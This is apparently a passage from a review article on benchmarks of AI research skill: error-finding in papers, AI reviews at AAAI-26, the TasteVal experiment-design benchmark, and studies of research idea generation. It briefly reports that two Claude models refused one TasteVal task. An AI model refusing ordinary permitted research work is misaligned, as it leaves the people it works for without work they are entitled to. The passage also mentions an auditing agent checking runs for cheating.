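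These rates are probably too low, because GPT-4.1 first discarded tentative criticisms and ambiguous ones did not count as false. The judges of general criticisms agreed with each other much less than the judges of planted errors did (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, against 0.90 or more), and no human checked their verdicts. Skepthical had a further advantage because its own mathematics module checked the mathematical criticisms from all the systems, so a mistake in that module could produce a false criticism and then accept it as valid.

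### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error usually changes one passage and leaves the rest of the paper intact. If the abstract mentions 140 galaxies and the table lists 14, a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the two. Natural errors often spread through the paper. If a team miscounted the repeated pages in its training data, the abstract, tables and conclusion would contain the same wrong count, and a reviewer would have to notice that the count was implausible.

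Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built the SPOT benchmark from natural errors. They searched withdrawn preprints and PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and included only errors that a paper's authors had acknowledged. SPOT has 91 errors in 83 papers from ten scientific fields. Of the 91, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The most common kinds are faulty equations or proofs (37) and duplicated images (27).

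OpenAI's o3, the best model of early 2025, found 21.1% of the errors. It reported roughly four errors per paper, and only 6.1% of its reports matched the answer key (its precision). The scoring was strict, since the model had to give the right location and any real error missing from the key counted as a false alarm. Results varied greatly by type of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

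Newer models do much better on part of SPOT. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested models on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single call. Google's tool, PAT, found 26 (89.7%) by dividing each paper into parts and using more computation on the difficult ones. These figures aren't comparable with o3's 21.1%, because they leave out the images and the LLM judge accepted any equivalent description of the error. The withdrawal notices are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training, and PAT's last step uses Google search. Even so, models have probably become much better at checking proofs.

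The test did not measure false alarms, but a survey of authors who used PAT before submitting to ICML gives some idea of how common they were. Of 733 respondents, 64.8% said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. More than 90% found it mostly or very helpful, and 31% ran new experiments because of it.

Teo and colleagues tested one system on both planted and natural errors. It caught over 70% of the planted contradictions of main claims, but only 16.1% of the natural errors in a set of withdrawn preprints, or 26.1% when similar criticisms also counted. Part of the gap arises because the system was designed for machine-learning papers, while the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, and because some withdrawal notices were too vague to match. The only reason given in one notice was a flaw in Lemma 9, and the LLM judge did not count a review that doubted the lemma's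 proof as an exact match. Even so, the gap is large enough that planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones.

Natural errors from withdrawn papers are not a representative sample either. Someone noticed each one after the paper became public, so the sample excludes mistakes that authors or reviewers caught earlier, which may be easier to spot, and mistakes nobody has found yet.

### AI reviews at AAAI-26

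Biswas and colleagues studied whether authors and reviewers find AI reviews useful, which tests on altered papers can't show. Their study took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). All 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The system used GPT-5 and examined each paper in five stages: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and didn't replace any human reviewers.

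The organisers received 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey, each about one review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and AI reviews had better averages than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents rated AI reviews worse than human reviews for overemphasising minor issues (0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

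These averages may exaggerate the advantage of the AI reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they are presumably harsher than fellow reviewers about human reviews that could get their papers rejected. The preference for AI reviews was stronger among authors. Everyone also knew which reviews came from an AI, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

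Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% said the AI review raised concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

In written comments, people most often praised the reviews for turning criticisms into practical suggestions. The most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Others criticised nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings of the paper and a shallow understanding of the research area. One author wrote that the review "sometimes leaned toward exhaustive checklists" when it should have set priorities.

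### Finding errors and judging importance

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The baseline was a single prompt asking for a review. Two people independently judged whether each of 35 planted errors was a valid error that a reviewer should raise.

| Kind of error | Single prompt | Full system | Valid according to both people |
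|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% | 3 of 7 |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The system was best at finding errors of correctness and worst at finding errors of significance, which fits the complaints in the survey. However, fewer than half of the significance errors in the sample were worth raising, so a sensible reviewer would have ignored many of them. Across all five kinds of error, a reviewer who raised only the valid ones would score about 63%, roughly the same as the system.

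The system also failed to report some problems it had found. Its significance stage caught 53.3% of the significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 44.8%. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes the same failure in a test with 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. Its best system found only 27%, and some of the errors missing from its reviews were in its working notes. Reviewers have to choose which problems to mention, because a long list of correct but trivial criticisms is of limited use to a committee.

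Even a perfect score on planted significance errors would not show that a model can judge a paper's importance. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty, significance and missing controls out of their test because these generally have no clear answer key. GPT-5.5's score of 81.1% therefore does not measure whether it could recognise an error-free paper that contributes little.

The Sakana benchmark provides some evidence that the two abilities differ. Teo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 infer an overall score from the text of each AI review and compared it with the human reviewers' scores. For ICML 2025 papers, the correlation was 0.43 for their system and 0.44 for the reviewer from AI Scientist, although their system was at least four times as good at finding contradictions of main claims. The difference was also small for ICLR 2025 papers, at 0.59 against 0.54. Human scores are a noisy measure of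 importance, but finding many more errors apparently did little to improve agreement with them.

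## Designing experiments in sequence against human experts: TasteVal

Nobody ran the plans that models wrote for SCOPE. Researchers also seldom follow one fixed plan, because each result changes what is worth trying next. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model proposes an experiment, reads the result and proposes another, until it has used 40 hours of computing time. Human experts attempt the same tasks under the same rules, and both are scored only on the measured results of their plans.

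P-Zero Research released TasteVal in October 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn, who had both worked on MLE-bench, divide "research taste" into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark supplies the problem and tests the other two abilities, which they call experimental taste.

### A researcher who may not write code

An agent's score on MLE-bench depends on both its ideas and its programming, so a low score could come from weakness in either. TasteVal splits the work between two roles. The Researcher, which is the model or person being tested, describes experiments in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia chip for training AI models) and reports the results. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, and it is not told whether the Researcher is a human or a model.

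The Coder must not contribute any taste of its own. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and explains what was missing. In its reports, it may not interpret the results or suggest what to do next. One language model checks every description before the Coder sees it, and another checks every report before the Researcher does. In a test on 30 descriptions, the model that checks descriptions made the same decision as the benchmark's makers every time.

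Each task has training data, a validation set and a hidden test set. After each submission the Researcher sees the validation score but not the test score. The Researcher marks one submission as official, and its test score becomes the result of the run. A Researcher who tunes a method too closely to the validation set will therefore lose points on the test set.

The 40 hours include only the time when the chip is busy. A model can spend any amount of time thinking between experiments, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Only one experiment can run at a time.

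### Eight secret tasks and a public example

The eight tasks involve text and images. They include choosing data for training a language model, training one from scratch, predicting human preferences and making a model resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret to prevent contamination, but they published the criteria for a task:

- Nobody can get a high score by copying a solution from the internet.
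- The best achievable score is far beyond what experts reach.
- The work resembles what leading AI developers do.
- Scores are on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail.
- An expert can do far better than a simple baseline within 40 hours on one H100.
- The tasks together cover a wide range of AI research.

Each task took about 30 hours on average to design and build. The team then studied trial runs by agents, tried to cheat the scoring, and had a person attempt a solution.

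TasteVal's developers also published the full instructions for one task that they didn't use. The Researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small language model on the selection. The score is the model's average loss on clean text in those languages. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Each language counts equally, although the pool has about 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

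In the published first experiment, every language gets an equal share of about 55.5 million unfiltered tokens, so the model trains on the whole Zulu collection more than four times. The Researcher might next test whether a fourth pass over the Zulu text helps more than new pages in German, or whether deleting spam and menus helps. Filtering should bring the training text closer to the clean test text, but it also leaves less Zulu and so requires more repetition. The order of the experiments matters because their answers depend on one another.

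### Twenty-four experts

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had research experience directly related to the tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. Each expert was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and to write a short literature review. At that stage, the experts knew only roughly what the problem would be. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

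At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became that task's expert baseline. The baseline is demanding because it is the best result from about three people, while a model's score is an average of six runs per task. A model that matches the baseline is probably better than a typical expert in the group. However, the ban on AI help makes the baseline less demanding, since many researchers now use AI in their ordinary work.

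The format was also less natural for people. In the experts' best attempts, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per run, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the rejected human proposals lacked detail. The rejections probably did the experts little harm, because they used no computing time and the rejection rate per proposal was 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours of the human runs than in the first ten.

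### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

The compute multiplier compares how much computing time two researchers need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach the score / model's GPU-hours to reach the score.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. The worse run counts as taking all 40 hours, and the better run counts as taking only the hours it needed to first reach that score.

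Suppose that in the language task a simple baseline has a loss of 5.0 and the expert finishes at 4.0 after 40 hours. Model A reaches 4.0 after 16 hours and finishes at 3.8, so its compute multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5. Model B finishes at 4.2 after 40 hours. The expert reached that loss after 10 hours, so Model B's compute multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

The performance multiplier ignores time and compares only the final results. It sets the simple baseline at 0 and the expert at 1:

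performance multiplier = (baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − expert's loss).

Model A gets (5.0 − 3.8) / (5.0 − 4.0), or 1.2, and Model B gets 0.8. Model B's final score is fairly close to the expert's, but the expert needed only a quarter of the time to reach that level.

TasteVal calculates a model's overall compute multiplier by taking the geometric mean of its runs on each task, then the geometric mean across tasks. A run at 2 and a run at 0.5 therefore average to 1. The performance multiplier uses an ordinary average over runs and a geometric mean over tasks.

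A compute multiplier of 2 means reaching a given score in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that half as many chips would be enough, because more time lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, while more chips only allow more experiments per round.

### Linking GPT-4 to the expert scale

The comparison with experts can't distinguish between very weak models. All models whose final score is worse than the expert's first submission get the same multiplier, because the method shows only that the expert passed them almost immediately. The comparison also gives little information about very strong models, because improvement beyond the expert's final score has no effect.

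Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references: GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, and assign the experts Opus 4.8's release date. For each score, a reference's computing time is the least that any of its runs needed to reach that score.

Other models link the two references, GPT-4 and the experts. Suppose that on one task a linking model is 1.5 times as efficient as GPT-4 but only 0.06 times as efficient as the experts. The experts are then 1.5/0.06, or 25, times as efficient as GPT-4. A weaker model with a multiplier of 0.5 against GPT-4 gets 0.5/25, or 0.02, on the expert scale. The calculation uses the geometric mean over all models that can be measured against both references, meaning those with an overall multiplier between 0.05 and 3 against each.

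This assumes the ratio between two references is the same at every score, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The ratios differ by up to ninefold between tasks, so the team calculates them separately for each one. The figure for Opus 5.5 also depends on this conversion, because the team first compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0.

### What the models scored

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
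|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
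| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with less than half the computing time. In the standard set-up, it was the only model whose whole interval was above 1. The intervals of the top four models overlap a great deal, so their order is uncertain. The comparison does not include Gemini models.

The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. They also don't account for uncertainty in the experts' baseline, because Jaffe and Sherburn calculated them by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the experts' results fixed. The experts' performance varied greatly, so another 24 people might have set a noticeably higher or lower baseline. The evidence that Opus 5.5 beats the best of a few experts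 is therefore good, but somewhat weaker than an interval starting at 1.15 suggests.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks. This made little difference, since they scored 2.25 and 1.68 on the other seven.

Cheating doesn't seem to explain the high scores either. An auditing agent reviewed every run, and people confirmed each violation before discarding the submission. The auditor flagged no official submissions by the top four models. But it was built on Opus 5.5, so that model was partly judging its own work. Checking the flagged cases also can't reveal cheating that the auditor missed.

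### A break in one trend but not in the other

Between GPT-4 in June 2023 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about 85-fold. Two successive exponential trends fit this rise much better than a single one. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The best-fitting date for the change is 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

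The performance multiplier shows no significant break. It doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Both trends can hold because progress slows during a run. Early experiments bring large improvements, while later ones need more and more computing time for each small gain. A model that improves its final score slightly may therefore overtake many hours of the expert's work.

Suppose an expert's score, on the scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.15 each time the computing time doubles and reaches 1.0 after 40 hours. The expert would score 0.25 after 1.25 hours, 0.50 after about 4 hours and 0.85 after 20 hours. Suppose also that the final scores of successive models double at a steady pace.

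| Model's final score | Expert's time to reach it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 hours | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 4 hours | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 40 hours | 1.00 |

The first doubling of the score roughly triples the compute multiplier, and the second multiplies it by ten, although both doublings took the same number of months.

The real results look similar. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14, or about 0.7 doublings. The compute multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30, or about three doublings.

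Much of the acceleration may therefore come from the shape of the experts' progress, without any sudden change in how fast models improve. The statistical test can't rule this out, because it compared one straight line with two, and two lines would also fit a gradual upward curve better than one. The exact date is also uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the data, the break fell on 11 December in 48% of the samples and mostly at nearby releases in the rest. The final scores show a possible break on the same day, though this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.12).

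The faster trend is still useful for estimating how much computing time a model could save. It is also fairly robust, with typical doubling times of between 2.5 and 3.0 months whether the analysis compared every model directly with the experts, left out the two newest models or changed the method in other ways.

### How the models and the experts worked

The experts proposed about 49 experiments in their best attempts, while Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 per run. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment. In their best attempts, the experts cancelled about five experiments per run, while Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one. Fable 5.1 rarely abandoned an idea halfway and typically cancelled an experiment only because of a bug.

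Experts also monitored the work more closely than the models did. They could ask another agent, the Liaison, about the Coder's progress, and the median human run included 28 questions. Nearly a third of the models' runs included none, and the median among the rest was 4.

The models were worse at judging whether a result was more than chance. In the hypothetical study of repeated pages, training the same model twice with different random seeds might give arithmetic scores of 61.0% and 62.5%. If a model trained with a new filter then scores 63%, the improvement may be luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the humans with the strongest runs measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

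Fable 5.1 still beat the baseline on average. This suggests that the habit does little harm on these tasks, which were designed to have low scoring noise. It could do far more harm in research where the measurements are poor.

Newer models made better use of the last hours. After the first 30 GPU-hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved on the test set, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often just adjusted the numerical settings of their first working method.

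Opus 5.0's taste, as Tasteval measures it, also improved with more thinking. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium one and 1.29 at the highest. The team then made it keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. With this change, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment, and it read more of the literature. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times that of the highest ordinary setting, and it cost 53% more, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

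### No invented methods

To find out whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. The labels came from Claude Fable 5.0, which could search the web for earlier versions of each method. The four classes would look like this in the study of repeated pages:

| Class | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe | Adjust the cut-off of a published filter |
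| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way | Use a published filter together with a published quality score |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a published part | Make the filter compare the steps of a calculation instead of the words |
| Invented | Has a part with no precedent in the literature | Remove repetition by a mechanism nobody has described |

None of the 540 submissions was labelled "invented", and neither were any of the about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including those that failed. Runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 mostly ended in tuned submissions, and runs above 0.5 mostly ended in composed ones. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than 1 modified submission in 30.

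The experts invented nothing either. Of their official submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The models' lack of invention is therefore poor evidence that they lack an originality that people have. The bar for invention is high, since a search of the whole literature will find a precedent for most things. A researcher with 40 hours of computing time is also usually wise to combine methods that already work. The results do show that good scores on TasteVal don't require invention, so rising scores are no evidence that models are getting better at it.

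### Two changes to the set-up

Dividing the work between a Researcher and a Coder might hold models back, because the Researcher never sees the code. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two is 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Working alone, the model did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it cost $101 per run instead of $190.

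This test used the same model as Coder and Researcher, so it can't show whether an older Coder limits a stronger Researcher such as Opus 5.5.

For the second change, the team removed the validation set and the scoring function from four of the tasks and said only that a hidden score existed. Researchers at an AI company usually have to work out for themselves how to measure progress, whereas TasteVal normally provides a validation score that predicts the final score well.

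| Model | Compute multiplier with scores | Without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

The multiplier fell by about half for Opus 5.0 and somewhat more for Opus 4.5. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, but a loss of this kind is plausible. Both models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built them from public datasets that it guessed were similar to the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly.

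The experts worked with the scores visible, so the figure of 0.54 doesn't mean that they would be twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 with the scores hidden. They would presumably have been less efficient without the scores too. The experiment didn't measure by how much, and this is its most useful missing measurement, since real research is closer to the version without scores.

### Biases in both directions

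Jaffe and Sherburn list reasons why the multipliers may be too high or too low as a guide to real AI research. The tasks are easy to check, typically taking less than ten minutes to score, and they fit on one chip, whereas leading developers use thousands. The makers rated their own tasks 7.5 on average on a 16-point scale of messiness, about twice the 3.7 for an earlier set of tasks from the evaluator METR. But TasteVal lacks some of the factors that matter most in research, such as an unclear goal and the need to coordinate with others.

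On the other side, the team made little effort to find the best set-up for the models, and the models cost far less to run. A run with Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the attempt with the best validation score. The extra runs would be much less useful in research without a reliable validation score, so the two biases don't simply cancel out.

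The rate of improvement may underestimate future progress if developers have not yet trained models specifically for experimental taste. It may also underestimate progress on work that uses many chips at once. But much of the progress so far has come from tuning and combining known methods, and it could slow once further gains require new ideas.

TasteVal's largest omission is the choice of problem. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested research taste in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In the test by Baig and colleagues, models were worse than researchers at judging AI safety proposals. Both tests used different kinds of task from TasteVal's, but their results suggest that choosing a problem is a separate and harder skill for models.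 Hall and Myers describe TasteVal's trend as one in AI's ability to "self-direct research", which is too broad because every Researcher in TasteVal starts with a problem and a score to improve.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement from TasteVal into a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone would make AI progress speed itself up rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that models get better at choosing problems as fast as they improve at the skills TasteVal measures, and that the rate on one chip also holds for full-scale research.

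The simulation also started from one forecaster's settings from August 2026, and forecasts have changed since. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

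### Tasks that outsiders can't inspect

Secrecy protects TasteVal from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the eight tasks resemble work at a leading developer, whether they happen to suit models, or whether each expert was well matched to the task. Readers have to trust TasteVal's makers on these points, which affect the scores.

The simple baselines are hidden too, and the performance multiplier depends on them. If the baseline in the language example had a loss of 6.0 instead of 5.0, Model A's performance multiplier would fall from 1.2 to 1.1 and Model B's would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. A weaker baseline makes every model look closer to the expert. The compute multiplier doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on when each run reached a given score.

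The published example task, detailed rules and many reanalyses make the results easier to trust, but they can't replace inspecting the real tasks. An independent evaluator could do that in private, or P-Zero could publish each task after retiring it. The multipliers differ so much between tasks that separate results for each of the eight, even without task descriptions, would help readers see whether Opus 5.5 beats the experts on most tasks or leads overall because of a few.

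## Choosing ideas and predicting which will work

In TasteVal, the best model outperformed the experts at designing experiments, but the benchmark supplied the problem. Researchers normally have to think of an idea first and decide whether it is worth weeks of work. Between experiments, they also have to guess which of several options will work best, because they can't try them all.

### A blind comparison of ideas

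Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from a language model with ideas from researchers in natural language processing (NLP). They paid 49 researchers $300 each to write one idea within ten days and offered $1,000 for each of the five best. Every idea had to be a new prompting method (a way of instructing an existing model) on one of seven topics, such as coding or safety. Such projects need little computing power, so other people could later carry them out.

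An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced the AI ideas. For each topic, it looked up related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs over five rounds and sent its top choices to the reviewers. For a third set, Si picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand.

Reviewers might have recognised the AI ideas by their format or tone, so the human writers and the AI agent filled in the same template, from a problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, the same as guessing. In the main study, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10.

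| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on novelty, and the difference was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. No other difference between the human ideas and those the agent chose itself was significant in all three tests.

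Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their ideas in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The study therefore compared human ideas that were fairly ordinary by the writers' own standards with the ideas the agent ranked highest from a large pool.

The reviewers also agreed very little with each other. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups ranked the same ideas near the top or the bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 papers on language models, where reviewers had seen results.

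Language models were no better as judges. The agent's own ranking method matched the reviewers' verdicts on 53.3% of the ideas, and the four other methods scored between 43.3% and 51.7%. With only about 70 ideas, those differences could be due to chance. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, both presented as proposals, the same ranking method had picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The good proposals may have been easier to recognise in that test because the proposals described finished projects, and researchers often improve a plan after seeing their first results.

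### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose topics they knew and received a random idea from those topics, without being told whether it came from a human or an AI. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

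| Average score | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each of the four measures. The human ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and hardly changed on the other three measures. The AI ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas on all four.

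After execution, the human ideas had higher average scores on every measure, but this reversal is less certain. The differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score were significant when the team counted all 181 reviews separately, but no difference was significant when it counted each project once. The second test is safer because four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about whose ideas are better.

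Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. The researchers made about three changes to each idea in both groups. But in six AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of these projects had proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages, a plan that excited a reviewer of the original idea. Si and colleagues found that the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly further when they excluded these six projects.

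The larger cause was probably that reviewers could see results. Before execution, they often assumed that a method would work, and models similarly pass weak proposals in SoundnessBench. Afterwards, they could see, for example, that "Empathetic Cascading Networks", an elaborate AI proposal, did not clearly beat a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

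The published drop may still be too large. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had unusually high scores for expected effectiveness, averaging 6.00 against about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, against 5.10 for all 49. When reviewers agree so little, an unusually high average is partly luck, and some of the excess should disappear in a second set of reviews whatever the experiments show. Measured from the first study's averages, effectiveness scores fell by about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and 0.3 for the human ideas. The difference of about one point is still substantial, though smaller than the reported 1.8.

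Ideas' scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas, the excitement scores were moderately negatively correlated. A benchmark based on experts' opinions of written proposals therefore mostly measures how promising the ideas look. This probably favours language models, which can produce hundreds of attractive proposals without testing whether any of them work.

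These results apply to ideas prompted from one 2024 model, and newer models may have better ideas. It has also become possible to test ideas without human labour. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas and wrote the code to test them. Many of the experiments ran successfully, and the best of each model's 50 ideas could beat the original baseline. Finding one such idea among 50 is much easier than producing good ideas on average, but it may be enough for a laboratory when each experiment is cheap.

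### Picking the better of two ideas

When experiments are expensive, researchers have to choose which ideas to test. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict which of two methods will perform better. It scores the predictions against measured results from published papers, so the scores don't depend on how exciting a reviewer finds an idea.

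They built the pairs in four steps, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing most of the work:

1. They collected papers from leading conferences on language, vision, robotics and machine learning, and removed those that did not test a method.
2. The model extracted the results and summarised each method without mentioning how well it did. For an older method used as a baseline, it summarised the paper that had introduced that method, because a competitor's description might be short or unfair.
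3. They paired methods only within the same paper, where the conditions should be comparable.
4. The method that won on more benchmarks became the right answer. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

One example compares two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) on three benchmarks. The training set has 6,000 pairs and the test set has 1,585. In every test pair, at least one idea appeared after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ends.

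Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers and earned a bonus for catching each other's mistakes. The most common error was treating a low score as bad on a measure where lower is better. Over four rounds of checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

### Tuned and untuned models

GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% without special training, even when a program found and summarised earlier papers for it. Reasoning models such as o3 did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 older pairs, and its score rose to 77.0%. Training it on its own written reasoning as well as the answers removed the improvement, perhaps because a model that is so often wrong doesn't produce good reasoning to learn from.

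Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, which is too harsh. Like Tampered ML's both-orders accuracy, their measure requires a correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score only about 25%. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer when the order was swapped on a fifth of the pairs, its average accuracy across the two orders would have been about 62%, but the published scores don't show how often this happened. The untuned models were clearly unreliable, but some of the gain from training may have come from making their answers consistent.

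Wen and colleagues also checked whether the tuned system had learned a shortcut. Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the older ones, so a program could do well by picking the newer idea. The system's accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won, and it changed little when the names of famous laboratories were added to the losing ideas.

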